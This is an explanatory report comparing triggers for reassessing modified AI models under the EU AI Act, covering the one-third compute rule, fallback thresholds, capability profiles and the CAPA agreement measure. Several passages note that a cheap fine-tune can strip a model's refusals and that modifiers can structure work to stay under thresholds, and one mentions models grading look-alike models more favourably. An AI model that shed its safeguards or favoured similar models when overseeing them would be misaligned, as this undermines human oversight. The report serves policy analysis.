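# When a modified AI model needs a full new safety assessment: comparing the triggers

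## What a reassessment trigger decides

Developers of advanced AI models usually test them for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards before release, and the European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, requires this for the most capable ones. Developers then train the models further, connect them to new tools, let them accept new kinds of input and compress them to save money, and outsiders who get hold of a model do the same. Any of these changes can make the original assessment out of date, but a full assessment costs too much to repeat after every one. Regulators and developers therefore need a reassessment trigger, a condition that determines which changes require a new full assessment.

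Suppose a company assesses and releases a language model, then changes it four times within a year. An engineer trains it for an afternoon on ten thousand customer-service conversations. A research team trains it for several more weeks on scientific text and code. A product team gives it a web browser. An operations team compresses it by storing its numbers at lower precision, so it runs on cheaper hardware. A reassessment trigger decides which of these changes require a full new assessment.

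The weeks of extra training take the most effort, but a change that takes little effort can also make a model less safe. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research in which cheap, brief training undid a model's safety training and left its abilities largely intact, sometimes without anyone intending it. The browser lets the model read and act on pages that nobody used in testing. Compression tends to make a model slightly less capable, and it may also make the model less likely to refuse dangerous requests.

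### How developers make and change a model

A model is a very large set of numbers (its parameters) in a particular arrangement (its architecture). In training, a computer feeds the model text as tokens, which are short words or parts of words. It compares the model's prediction of the next token with the actual one and adjusts the parameters to make the predictions slightly better. The first and largest round, pre-training, can cover trillions of tokens and gives the model most of its general ability. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller or more specialised set of data or tasks. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions, refuse harmful requests or work in a specialist field such as medicine. Both processes adjust the same parameters, so there is no sharp technical line between a long fine-tune and more pre-training.

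Deployment means making the trained model available for use through a website, through an interface for other companies' software, or by publishing its parameters for download. After that, the parameters normally stay fixed. When a chatbot remembers a user's name from last week, its parameters usually have not changed. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) argue that such memory features only change the text the model receives.

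Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For large language models of the usual design, a simple approximation works well:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six stands for roughly two operations per parameter to make each guess and four to work out the correction. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which comes to about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one NVIDIA A100, a data-centre chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. Training the Commission's example model in a week would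 therefore take about 400 of those chips, and more in practice, because chips rarely reach their rated speed.

The formula also gives the training compute needed for a change. If the company's model had these dimensions and the customer-service conversations ran to 10 million tokens, the fine-tuning would take about 2.3 × 10^17 FLOP, or three millionths of the original compute. Training on another 1.5 trillion tokens of science and code would take 3.4 × 10^22 FLOP, about 45% of the original. (The parameter count cancels out, so the share of compute equals the share of tokens.) Adding the browser takes no training compute, and simple compression takes almost none. These figures measure the compute used for each change, which is at best an easily measured proxy for how much the risk has changed.

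### The model and the system around it

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as trained parameters and architecture, and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. Content filters and search tools are therefore part of the system. Three of the company's four changes alter the parameters; the fourth, the browser, does not. Pacchiardi and colleagues similarly distinguish changes to the model, such as fine-tuning and quantisation (compression by lowering numerical precision), from changes to its affordances (what its surroundings enable it to do), such as adding tools.

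The line between a model and the system built around it is less clear in practice. A developer may fine-tune a model to use a browser and then attach the browser, which changes both the model and the system. Sun and colleagues reviewed the academic literature and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that the boundary is often unclear, although laws increasingly use it to assign duties. In a Chinese case they describe, over an application called AlienChat, the court blamed the system's developer for obscene output, rather than the underlying model's developer, because components of the system had caused the model to produce it.

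So a trigger that covers only changes to the model will miss the browser unless its drafters address tools explicitly. Companies may sign the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. The Code's safety chapter covers only models, but signatories accept that an assessment should include, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the system architecture, the software around the model and the computing resources available while it answers.

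### Newness, responsibility and risk

People debating modified models often conflate three questions: whether the changed model is legally new, who is responsible for it, and whether someone must assess its risk again. For a given change, answering one of these questions may not answer the others.

The company that does the weeks of extra training is the model's provider under EU law, because it developed the model and placed it on the EU market under its own name. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. They treat a model's lifecycle as starting with the large pre-training run and including everything the provider does to the model later. The extra training therefore creates neither a new model nor a new responsible party, but this doesn't settle whether the model's risks need to be reassessed. The most advanced general-purpose models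 are classed as models with systemic risk, and the law presumes that this class includes any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The guidelines expect providers of these models to assess risk continuously, and suggest more thorough work at regular intervals and before key decisions.

If an unrelated company downloads the same model and carries out exactly the same training, it is a downstream modifier. *Recital 97* of the EU AI Act accepts that developers may fine-tune a model into a new one, but doesn't state when this happens. The Commission treats the modifier as the provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original training compute. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary, states that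 this threshold never applies to the original provider. If the modifier crosses it and the original model carried systemic risk, the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the duties to assess and reduce that risk. The parameters and the danger could be the same in both cases, which differ only in who did the training.

An outsider's afternoon of fine-tuning does not create a new model or a new provider under the one-third test, even though it may sharply raise the risk. The original provider still has duties, but Williams and colleagues doubt that original developers can predict every modification others will make.

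Responsibility can also move when nothing technical has changed. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), describes a company that licenses a general-purpose chat system and builds a tool on it to filter job applicants. Because the company changed the system's purpose, it becomes the provider of a "high-risk" system, a separate category in the Act for sensitive uses such as recruitment.

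A reassessment trigger is a condition that, once met, requires a full reassessment of a modified model or makes someone newly responsible for one. Applying it doesn't require deciding whether the model is new, which is a matter of convention. Pacchiardi and colleagues see no objective point at which an altered model becomes a distinct one, and compare the puzzle to the ship of Theseus, whose owners replaced every plank. On the Commission's reading, a rule that applied only once a model was found to be new would almost never cover a provider's changes to its own model.

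### Full reassessments and light checks

Reassessing a model can mean an afternoon of automated tests or months of work. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* provides for both. In a full assessment, the developer identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. Signatories do this at least before placing a model on the market, and again when certain later conditions arise. Between full assessments, they run "lighter-touch" evaluations at "trigger points" they choose in advance, such as after a certain time or amount of compute, or when the model gains users or affordances. A trigger point sets off only the lighter evaluation, but a worrying result can then lead to a broader assessment or a full one.

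Even in a full reassessment, the Code lets developers keep the parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate. CERRE notes that, under the EU's general guide to product rules, manufacturers likewise do not have to repeat tests on aspects that a modification has not affected. For the compressed model, the company might keep its analysis of who would misuse the model and how, and rerun only the tests of its capabilities and refusals.

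If a light check follows every update, the threshold for a full reassessment can be higher, because the check may detect a change that the trigger misses. This works only if the check tests for the relevant kind of change. For example, an automated quiz on scientific knowledge will not show that a model has stopped refusing dangerous requests.

### What makes a trigger good or bad

Williams and colleagues say a good criterion tracks risk, is easy to measure and hard to game, and does not apply to too many developers. Heim and Koessler look for similar qualities in a compute threshold, and add that developers should be able to work out the value early and outsiders should be able to verify it. Five standards cover most of these qualities.

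A trigger's most serious failure is missing a risky change, since catching those changes is its purpose. A rule based only on the length of a training run will miss an afternoon of fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals.

False alarms matter because there are so many modified models. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) reports more than 80,000 fine-tuned or modified versions of Llama, Meta's family of downloadable models, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face alone. A trigger that wrongly caught 1% of them would require more than 800 full assessments, many from small firms or individuals.

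Triggers differ in how much work they take to apply, apart from the work of any assessment that follows. Counting training tokens takes almost no work, but finding out whether a model has become better at hacking means building or buying good tests and running them on both versions.

Triggers also differ in when a developer can apply them. A developer can estimate compute before a training run begins, and the Commission accepts estimates within a 30% margin of error. Williams and colleagues point out in their comparison of criteria that a developer can observe a gain in capability, or a rise in the cost of running the model, only after making the change. That delay is tolerable if the developer tests the modified model before releasing it, but much less so if the developer has already published the parameters, because nobody can recall the copies.

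The last standard is how well a trigger resists gaming. A modifier who knows the threshold can stop just short of it or arrange the work so that less of it counts.

No measure does well on all five. Heim and Koessler judge that capability tests and direct estimates of risk track danger more closely than compute does, but are much harder to carry out. They would therefore use compute as a first filter to decide which models need a closer look, and use more precise measures to choose safeguards.

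### The reference version

Every trigger compares the modified model with an earlier version, and the choice of that version can decide whether a reassessment happens. Suppose a company reassesses its model whenever the score on a test of hacking skill rises by 10 points, and each monthly update adds 3. If the company compares each update with the previous month's version, no update ever triggers a reassessment, however skilled the model becomes. The fourth update would trigger one, at 12 points, if the company compared it with the last fully assessed version. Always comparing with the first release causes too many reassessments, because once the model is 10 points above that release, every later update requires a full reassessment, even if the company has just done one. The last fully assessed version is the sensible reference, and a light check should not replace it with a newer one.

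A reference version also has to include the conditions of the original test. If the company assessed its model without a browser and behind a strict content filter, the findings apply to that setup. CERRE observes that a high-risk system has an initial assessment, tied to an intended purpose, that later changes can be judged against, but that general-purpose systems generally lack one. Downstream modifiers may also know little about how the original developer built or tested the model.

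### Five families of trigger

Proposed triggers fall into five families. The first sets a limit on the compute used for a modification, as a share of the compute used to train the original model. The second compares test results before and after the modification, and requires reassessment when the model's capabilities or behaviour have changed enough. The third depends on the kind of change, so a new type of input, a new tool or a new architecture counts however small the change is. The fourth applies when the change undermines the findings that supported the earlier approval, which is close to what EU product law calls a "substantial modification". The fifth relies on regular reviews, and on the developer's judgement between them. Rules in force often combine these triggers. For example, the timing of the Code's light checks can depend on elapsed time, compute and affordances.

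## Triggers based on a share of training compute

The most developed trigger of this kind is the European Commission's one-third rule, under which a downstream modifier becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission set out the rule in its guidelines of 18 July 2025 and explained in an annex how to count the compute.

### From "significant change" to one-third

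The Commission based its "significant change" test for modifiers on an analogy with the Blue Guide, the EU's general guide to product rules, under which a product may count as new after "important changes or overhauls" to its performance, purpose or type. The test covers a model's generality (the range of tasks it can do), capabilities and systemic risk. Because it is hard to apply directly, the Commission uses the one-third rule as a numerical indicator.

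It is unclear how much weight the indicator carries when it conflicts with the underlying "significant change" test. The Commission uses a similar indicator, 10^23 FLOP of training compute, to identify general-purpose models, but describes exceptions to it. A model above 10^23 FLOP is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, and some models below that threshold may still qualify. The Commission describes no such exceptions for modifiers, although it says that it will always need to assess individual cases. A modifier who greatly increases a model's capabilities with very little compute could become a provider under the "significant change" test. However, the Commission writes in its published answers to common questions that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. In practice, a modifier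 who uses less than that probably won't be treated as a provider, but this is not guaranteed.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. But the Commission follows them when enforcing the Act, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

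As of early December 2026, there is no sign that the Commission has revised the guidelines since enforcement began. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two different 2026 dates for the guidelines, but it describes the July 2025 criteria, so the dates are probably mistakes. The Commission has said it will review the guidelines when practical experience, court rulings or technical developments require it.

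### When the original compute is unknown

Developers often keep their training compute secret. If a modifier cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission replaces the one-third threshold with a fixed one. The fixed threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) for any other general-purpose model.

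These fallbacks almost always set a tighter limit than a third of the original model's actual compute. A model that the Act presumes to carry systemic risk because of its compute has used more than 10^25 FLOP, so a third of its actual figure is always higher than the fallback. For nearly all other general-purpose models, a third of the actual figure is also higher than the lower fallback. A modifier who doesn't know the original compute therefore has good reason to ask the original provider for it, though the provider may not have to answer. According to the European Commission, providers must record the computing resources they used in the documentation they keep for the authorities, but the Commission does not list those resources among the information they owe to companies building on their models.

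The higher fallback depends on the Act's threshold for systemic risk, which may change. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the 10^25 figure, but that it had not committed to doing so, even though tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the following months. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, the higher fallback would rise tenfold, but the trigger for modifiers who know the original model's compute would not change.

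### A worked example

Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. Using the approximation C ≈ 6 × P × D:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

A modifier becomes a provider if they use more than a third of this training compute. A third is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which is enough to train the same model on another 5 trillion tokens.

Suppose a company fine-tunes the model on 1 billion tokens, the equivalent of several thousand books. This takes 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP, or 1/5,000 of the threshold. In the annex, the Commission takes the peak speed of an H100, a widely used data-centre chip, as 989 trillion operations per second and assumes that training achieves half of that. At this rate, the fine-tuning would take about 236 chip-hours, or a little over a day on eight chips. Reaching the threshold would take about 1.2 million chip-hours, or seven weeks on a thousand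 chips. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour (an assumption for illustration), the fine-tuning would cost about $500 and reaching the threshold about $2.4 million.

If the original developer had not disclosed how many tokens it used, and the modifier had no other way to estimate the original training compute, the fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP would apply. This is about 1/63 of the true one-third threshold. The modifier would reach it after about 79 billion tokens, so the 1-billion-token fine-tune would still fall far short.

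### What counts as training compute

The Commission counts training compute in two ways. For a model without systemic risk, it counts only the compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. For a model with systemic risk, and when deciding whether a model belongs in that class, it counts all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The table shows how this wider count treats different activities.

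| Activity | Included in the wider count? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic (machine-written) training data that is not public, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one or uses as a starting point | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) | No |
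| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No |
| Training the parent model in distillation, where one model learns from another's outputs | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as reward models that score answers | No |
| Repeating intermediate calculations to save memory | No |

The Commission warns that the exclusions may change as technology evolves. Some exclusions let modifiers arrange their work so that less of the compute counts.

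The difference between the two counts can be large. The Commission gives the example of a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, while training on one takes about six. If the samples are of equal length and come from a model of the same size, the developer generates ten tokens for every one it trains on, which takes 20 operations per parameter. The wider count is therefore 26 operations per parameter for each training token, while the narrower count is six.

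Reinforcement learning is harder to classify. A model generates many answers, and training then makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The answers resemble private synthetic data, so the wider count probably includes the compute used to generate them. The narrower count covers only compute that contributes "directly" to parameter updates, and the Commission does not say whether generating answers qualifies.

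Developers can estimate compute from the model's design, as in the example above, or from hardware records. To use hardware records, they multiply the number of chips by the seconds of use, each chip's peak speed and the average share of that speed achieved. With either method, they count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision.

The one-third rule compares two such estimates. The Commission accepts a 30% margin of error in each, so the share calculated from them can be off by more than 30%. For example, a modifier might calculate a share of 33%. If the original compute was really 30% lower than estimated and the modification's compute 30% higher, the true share is 62%. If the errors run the other way, it is 18%. These are extreme cases, but they show that the threshold is less precise than it looks.

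### What a modifier must do after crossing the line

If a model has no systemic risk, a modifier that crosses the compute threshold does not have to carry out a safety assessment, but must document the modification for the authorities and for companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. These duties cover only the modification and the data used for it. A modifier based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. A modifier that releases the model under a genuinely free and open-source licence is exempt from the documentation duties and from appointing a representative, but must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary.

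If the original model carries systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too. The modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, so the notice may be due before training ends. The notice must state the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain how it was estimated. The modifier must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft and cyberattack. The modifier can argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. Pointing to safeguards is not enough, because the Commission believes that a model with good safeguards still poses risks that someone has to keep assessing.

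The one-third rule can trigger a full reassessment only when the original model already carried systemic risk. Even then, the Commission does not say how much of the earlier assessment the modifier may reuse. The AI Office's April 2025 draft for public consultation, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, proposed that the modifier carry out the risk assessment "anew" for the modified model, using any available information about the original. The final guidelines omit that sentence. They limit the documentation and copyright duties to the modification but put no such limit on the safety duties.

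The final guidelines also omit the draft's provision for models that start just below the systemic-risk threshold. Suppose the original model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train and a modifier adds 2 × 10^24. The total of 1.1 × 10^25 is above the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk, but the modification used only 22% of the original compute. Under the draft, the modifier would have taken on the safety duties, because nobody would have assessed the original for systemic risk. Under the final one-third rule, the modifier does not become a provider unless the Commission relies on the underlying "significant change" test. If the original provider had done the same training, it would have had to notify the Commission, because providers must track their models' total compute over the lifecycle. This gap affects original models trained with between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP.

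### Further training by the original provider

The one-third rule exempts the original provider because the Commission counts all of the provider's later work on a model, including work others do on its behalf, as part of the same model's lifecycle. The Commission reasons that developers build models iteratively, with techniques such as distillation, compression and merging, which makes it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. On this reading, a provider could double a model's training compute and still have the same model.

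In the April 2025 draft, the AI Office proposed compute thresholds for original providers too. A provider that modified its own model using more than about 3 × 10^21 FLOP would have created a "distinct model". For the safety duties, the threshold was about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Each distinct model would have needed its own documentation and risk assessment. The final guidelines dropped these thresholds and rely on continuous assessment instead.

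The asymmetry makes sense for assigning responsibility, because the original provider already has the duties that a modifier would acquire. It works less well for timing reassessments. Continuous assessment could detect a dangerous change that uses little compute, which a threshold would miss. But under the guidelines, no amount of further training automatically requires the provider to do a full reassessment, and the provider has some discretion over which decisions are important enough to need more thorough work.

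Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission applies that date to the model's whole lifecycle, so a provider's own updates do not bring it forward. Third parties may not get the same grace period. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) concludes that the rules seem to apply to a third party that significantly changes one of these models after 2 August 2025, though the firm expects questions about how this will work in practice.

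It is sometimes unclear who has modified the model, because many companies fine-tune models through a provider's online interface and never hold the parameters. The Commission would decide such cases individually, and suggests that control over the parameters may be an important factor. If so, the original provider would probably count as the modifier, and the one-third rule would not apply, however much compute the customer paid for.

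### Relative and fixed thresholds

The Commission expects a modification above the one-third threshold to change a model significantly, and it justifies each set of duties separately. It requires documentation because authorities and companies building on the model may need to know about the change. It applies the copyright duties because the modifier will probably have used a lot of data. It applies the systemic-risk duties, where the original model carried such risk, because the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would alter it. These are sensible reasons to have a threshold, but they don't explain why it should be a third rather than a tenth or a half, and the Commission cites no measurements of how models change at that level.

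The Commission chose a relative threshold because, it argues, this treats models equally regardless of size. Training on a given amount of data takes more compute for a larger model, so a fixed threshold would allow less additional data for large models than for small ones. With a relative threshold, the number of parameters cancels out.

The rule adjusts for model size, but it treats models differently according to how much data their developers used. For example, one model in the Commission's annex has 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so its threshold is 12 trillion further tokens. Another has 2.5 billion parameters and was trained on 12 trillion tokens, so its threshold is 4 trillion. Someone who trained each model on a further 5 trillion tokens would become the provider of the second but not of the first.

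The April 2025 draft used fixed thresholds for modifiers as well. It set them at a third of the compute that put a model in a legal category, while the final rule sets the threshold at a third of the compute used to train the model being modified. Orrick nevertheless describes the threshold as the same in both versions. The draft also put the lower boundary for general-purpose models at 10^22 FLOP, a tenth of the final figure. The table compares the resulting thresholds for three models.

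| Original model's training compute | Draft, April 2025 | Final rule, July 2025 | Final fallback if compute is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^23 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^21 | 6.7 × 10^22 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP (the worked example) | 3.3 × 10^21 | 2.1 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP, with systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 for safety duties | 1.7 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

The final rule is far more lenient than the draft. For the 70-billion-parameter model in the worked example, the threshold is 5 trillion tokens, up from about 8 billion in the draft. For models with systemic risk, the rule becomes more lenient as the original model gets larger. Someone could add 10^26 FLOP of training to the largest model in the table without becoming a provider, because that is only 20% of the original compute. But 10^26 FLOP is ten times the compute at which the Act would presume that a model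 trained from scratch carries systemic risk.

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of very large models that included a fixed threshold for fine-tuning, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. A fine-tuned version of such a model would have counted as a separate covered model, with its own developer responsible for it, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost over $10 million. This compute threshold for fine-tuning was 30% of the main one, so for a model just above 10^26 operations it would have been nearly the same as the EU's. For the largest model in the table, it would have been 6% of the original compute. In his veto message, Newsom objected that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous as the large,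 expensive ones the bill targeted.

### Compute as a first filter

The Commission's main argument for using compute is that it combines a model's size and the amount of training data in one number, which developers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission accepts that compute is an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, and says it will keep looking for other criteria that smaller companies could also apply. The AI Office was more explicit about the alternatives in the draft, where it judged benchmarks (the standard tests of model ability) too immature to be reliable criteria for classifying models, and called compute the best available metric for legal certainty.

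The Commission also presents the one-third rule as forward-looking, accepting that few modifications currently meet the criterion but expecting more to do so as modifiers use more compute. For now, almost everyone who fine-tunes a model can ignore the rule, which keeps the burden low but means the rule does little about present risks. In April 2025 the AI Office assumed that no downstream modification significantly changed systemic risk at the time. That assumption is hard to reconcile with the evidence that a short, cheap fine-tune can remove a model's safety training.

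Heim and Koessler's wider case for using compute as a first filter is mainly about total training compute, which broadly tracks a model's capability. The argument is weaker for modifications. More compute usually means a bigger change when a modifier continues training a model on broad data, but a small, carefully chosen dataset can greatly change particular behaviours with little compute.

A filter also needs a second stage, because the one-third rule gives nobody a reason to look again at a risky modification that falls below the threshold. The damage is limited when the rule makes someone a provider even though little has changed, since the modifier can show in its assessment that the risk is much the same.

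## Triggers based on measured change in capability or behaviour

A compute threshold measures the computation used to modify a model. A more direct approach is to test the model before and after the change, and require a full reassessment if the results differ by enough. Pacchiardi and colleagues make the most detailed case for this approach in their study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service.

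They argue that a modification matters because of how the model behaves afterwards, and that the amount of work involved is a poor guide to this. A developer can move a model to different chips, or rewrite the code that runs it, without changing any of its answers. Compression takes almost no compute but usually makes a model worse at some tasks. Before-and-after tests can tell these cases apart. They also work the same way whoever made the change, so they can cover a provider's own updates, which the one-third rule exempts. They can also cover techniques invented after regulators wrote the rule. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that could replace these tests by predicting how far a given amount of fine-tuning might change a model, and they doubt that one will appear soon.

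The Joint Research Centre published the study in October 2025 and says that work by its pool of outside experts informed the Commission's guidelines. But the Commission chose compute as its indicator, and the study represents only its authors' views. Their question was when a modified model counts as new, rather than when someone should reassess its risks. Their methods can serve both purposes, but some of their choices suit the first better.

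### Capability profiles

Their preferred method compares capability profiles, which are sets of scores for how well a model performs in several broad areas of ability. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, choose four areas:

- attention and search
- comprehension and expression
- learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning

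The scoring method comes from *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), which uses 16,108 questions from existing benchmarks. A language model first uses written criteria to rate how much of each ability a question demands, from 0 (none) to 5 or more. For example, one question gives four statements about how groups A, B, C, D and E overlap, and asks what follows about A and E. It might be rated 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for understanding other people's minds.

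The model being assessed then answers the questions. For each ability, the evaluators group the questions by level and leave out any that demand more of a different ability, since the model might fail those because it lacks the other ability. The model's score for each ability is the level at which it gets half the remaining questions right.

Unlike an ordinary percentage score, this does not depend on how hard the questions happen to be, so evaluators can replace old questions with new ones and still use the same scale. The ratings also help predict whether a model will succeed on questions it has not yet attempted. Burden and colleagues report that such predictions routinely score 0.85 or more on AUROC, a measure where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

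On this scale, OpenAI's older models GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and o1 average 2.3, 3.9 and 5.3. Burden and colleagues want to calibrate the levels against human performance, so that one person in 1,000 can do a level 3 task and one in 10,000 can do a level 4 task. A model that gained 0.3 levels could then do tasks that half as many people can do, and a model that gained 1.2 levels could do tasks that about a sixteenth as many can do. The top of the scale would have to be extrapolated, because checking a one-in-100,000 task directly would mean testing about 100,000 people.

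### Total change and largest change

A trigger needs a single number for how far apart two profiles are. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider two main options:

L1 distance = the sum of the changes in all the abilities, ignoring plus and minus signs

L∞ distance ("L-infinity") = the largest change in any one ability, ignoring its sign

They prefer L1 because it counts changes in every ability and adds up over successive updates. Suppose one update raises a model's reasoning by 0.3 and the next raises its search ability by 0.3. The L1 distance from the original is 0.3 after the first update and 0.6 after the second, while the L∞ distance is 0.3 both times. A long series of small improvements is therefore more likely to cross an L1 threshold than an L∞ threshold of the same size. The improvements add up this way only if later updates don't reverse earlier ones and the developer keeps comparing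 each new version with the last fully assessed one.

L1 cannot distinguish a small gain in every ability from a large gain in one. The table compares two modified versions of the same model.

| Ability | Original | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and search | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Comprehension and expression | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Learning and abstraction | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 4.0 | 4.3 | 5.2 |
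| **L1 distance from original** | | **1.2** | **1.2** |
| **L∞ distance from original** | | **0.3** | **1.2** |

Version A is slightly better than the original at everything. Version B can solve reasoning problems far harder than any the original could solve when the developer assessed it, so the earlier safety findings are probably less reliable for Version B. The L1 distance is the same for both versions. That is defensible if the question is whether the model is new, and Pacchiardi and colleagues say that profiles suit a regulator who wants only broad changes to count. But a safety trigger also has to catch narrow gains. One simple solution is to require reassessment when either of two limits is exceeded, for example an L1 distance of 1 or a rise of 0.5 in any single ability.

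Both distances are also the same whether abilities rise or fall. A compressed model that lost 0.3 in every ability would have the same L1 distance as Version A, although it would probably be less dangerous. A regulator worried mainly about new dangerous abilities could count gains and losses separately.

Even a sharp rise in dangerous knowledge might not show up in four such broad areas. A model trained on papers about pathogens could learn a lot of virology without getting better at reasoning or search. Zhou and colleagues have 18 scales, five of them for fields of knowledge. Pacchiardi and colleagues use only the four areas and expect to lose little sensitivity, but the loss could be serious when measuring dangerous knowledge.

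Adding scales also makes the L1 distance noisier. It sums the absolute differences between scores, so random errors accumulate instead of cancelling out. If retesting an unchanged model moves each score by 0.1 on average, its L1 distance from itself will be about 0.4 with four scales and 1.8 with 18. Evaluators should therefore test the original model twice to find out how much of the measured distance is noise.

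### Comparing answers question by question

The second method in the study compares the two versions' answers to individual questions. Two versions can have the same profile but get different questions right. A model's profile can also rise while most of its answers stay the same, if it improves sharply on the hardest questions but answers the easy ones exactly as before.

The study measures this with Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduced CAPA to study what happens when language models grade or train each other, and found that models gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after accounting for accuracy.

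CAPA adjusts for chance because accurate models agree often even if they are unrelated. If two models each get 90% of questions right and their mistakes are independent, both will be right on 81% of questions. The formula is:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each chose at random according to its own probabilities. To calculate it for one question, evaluators multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the results. They then average over all the questions. Expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach:

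expected agreement = p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) / (k − 1)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the right answer, and k is the number of options. Suppose there are four options, both models give the right answer an average probability of 0.8, and their observed agreement is 0.75:

expected agreement = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 = 0.653

CAPA = (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) ≈ 0.28

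CAPA runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the models agree no more than independent models would. A score of 0.28 is not necessarily evidence of a large change, because a model compared with itself scores 1 only if it is completely certain of every answer. Suppose the original model is certain of the right answer on half the questions. On the other half, it gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 and one wrong answer 0.4. Its average probability for the right answer is 0.8, as in the example, but its agreement with itself is only 0.76. That gives a CAPA of 0.31, which is only slightly higher than 0.28.

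A fixed CAPA threshold could therefore require a full reassessment of a model that had barely changed. Regulators could instead measure how far the modified model's CAPA score against the original falls below the score the original gets when compared with itself. They could also use a simpler version of CAPA that counts only the option each model chooses, so that a modified model giving the same answers as the original scores 1, but Pacchiardi and colleagues note that this version is less informative about how models will behave in use.

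CAPA depends heavily on which questions the evaluators choose. This is useful for examining one area, such as chemistry, but makes CAPA less suitable as a general measure. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer profiles mainly for this reason. CAPA is also designed for multiple-choice questions, and Goel and colleagues' extension to other formats is untested. Neither CAPA nor profiles, as proposed, would reveal much about what a model does when it works for hours as an agent.

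### Changes in what a model tends to do

A more serious gap in capability profiles is that they may miss a short fine-tune that stops a model refusing dangerous requests. The fine-tune may leave the model's abilities almost untouched, so the distance between the profiles before and after would be close to zero. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model's propensities, and therefore its risk, can change while its capabilities stay the same. They suggest adding propensities to the profile but leave this for future work.

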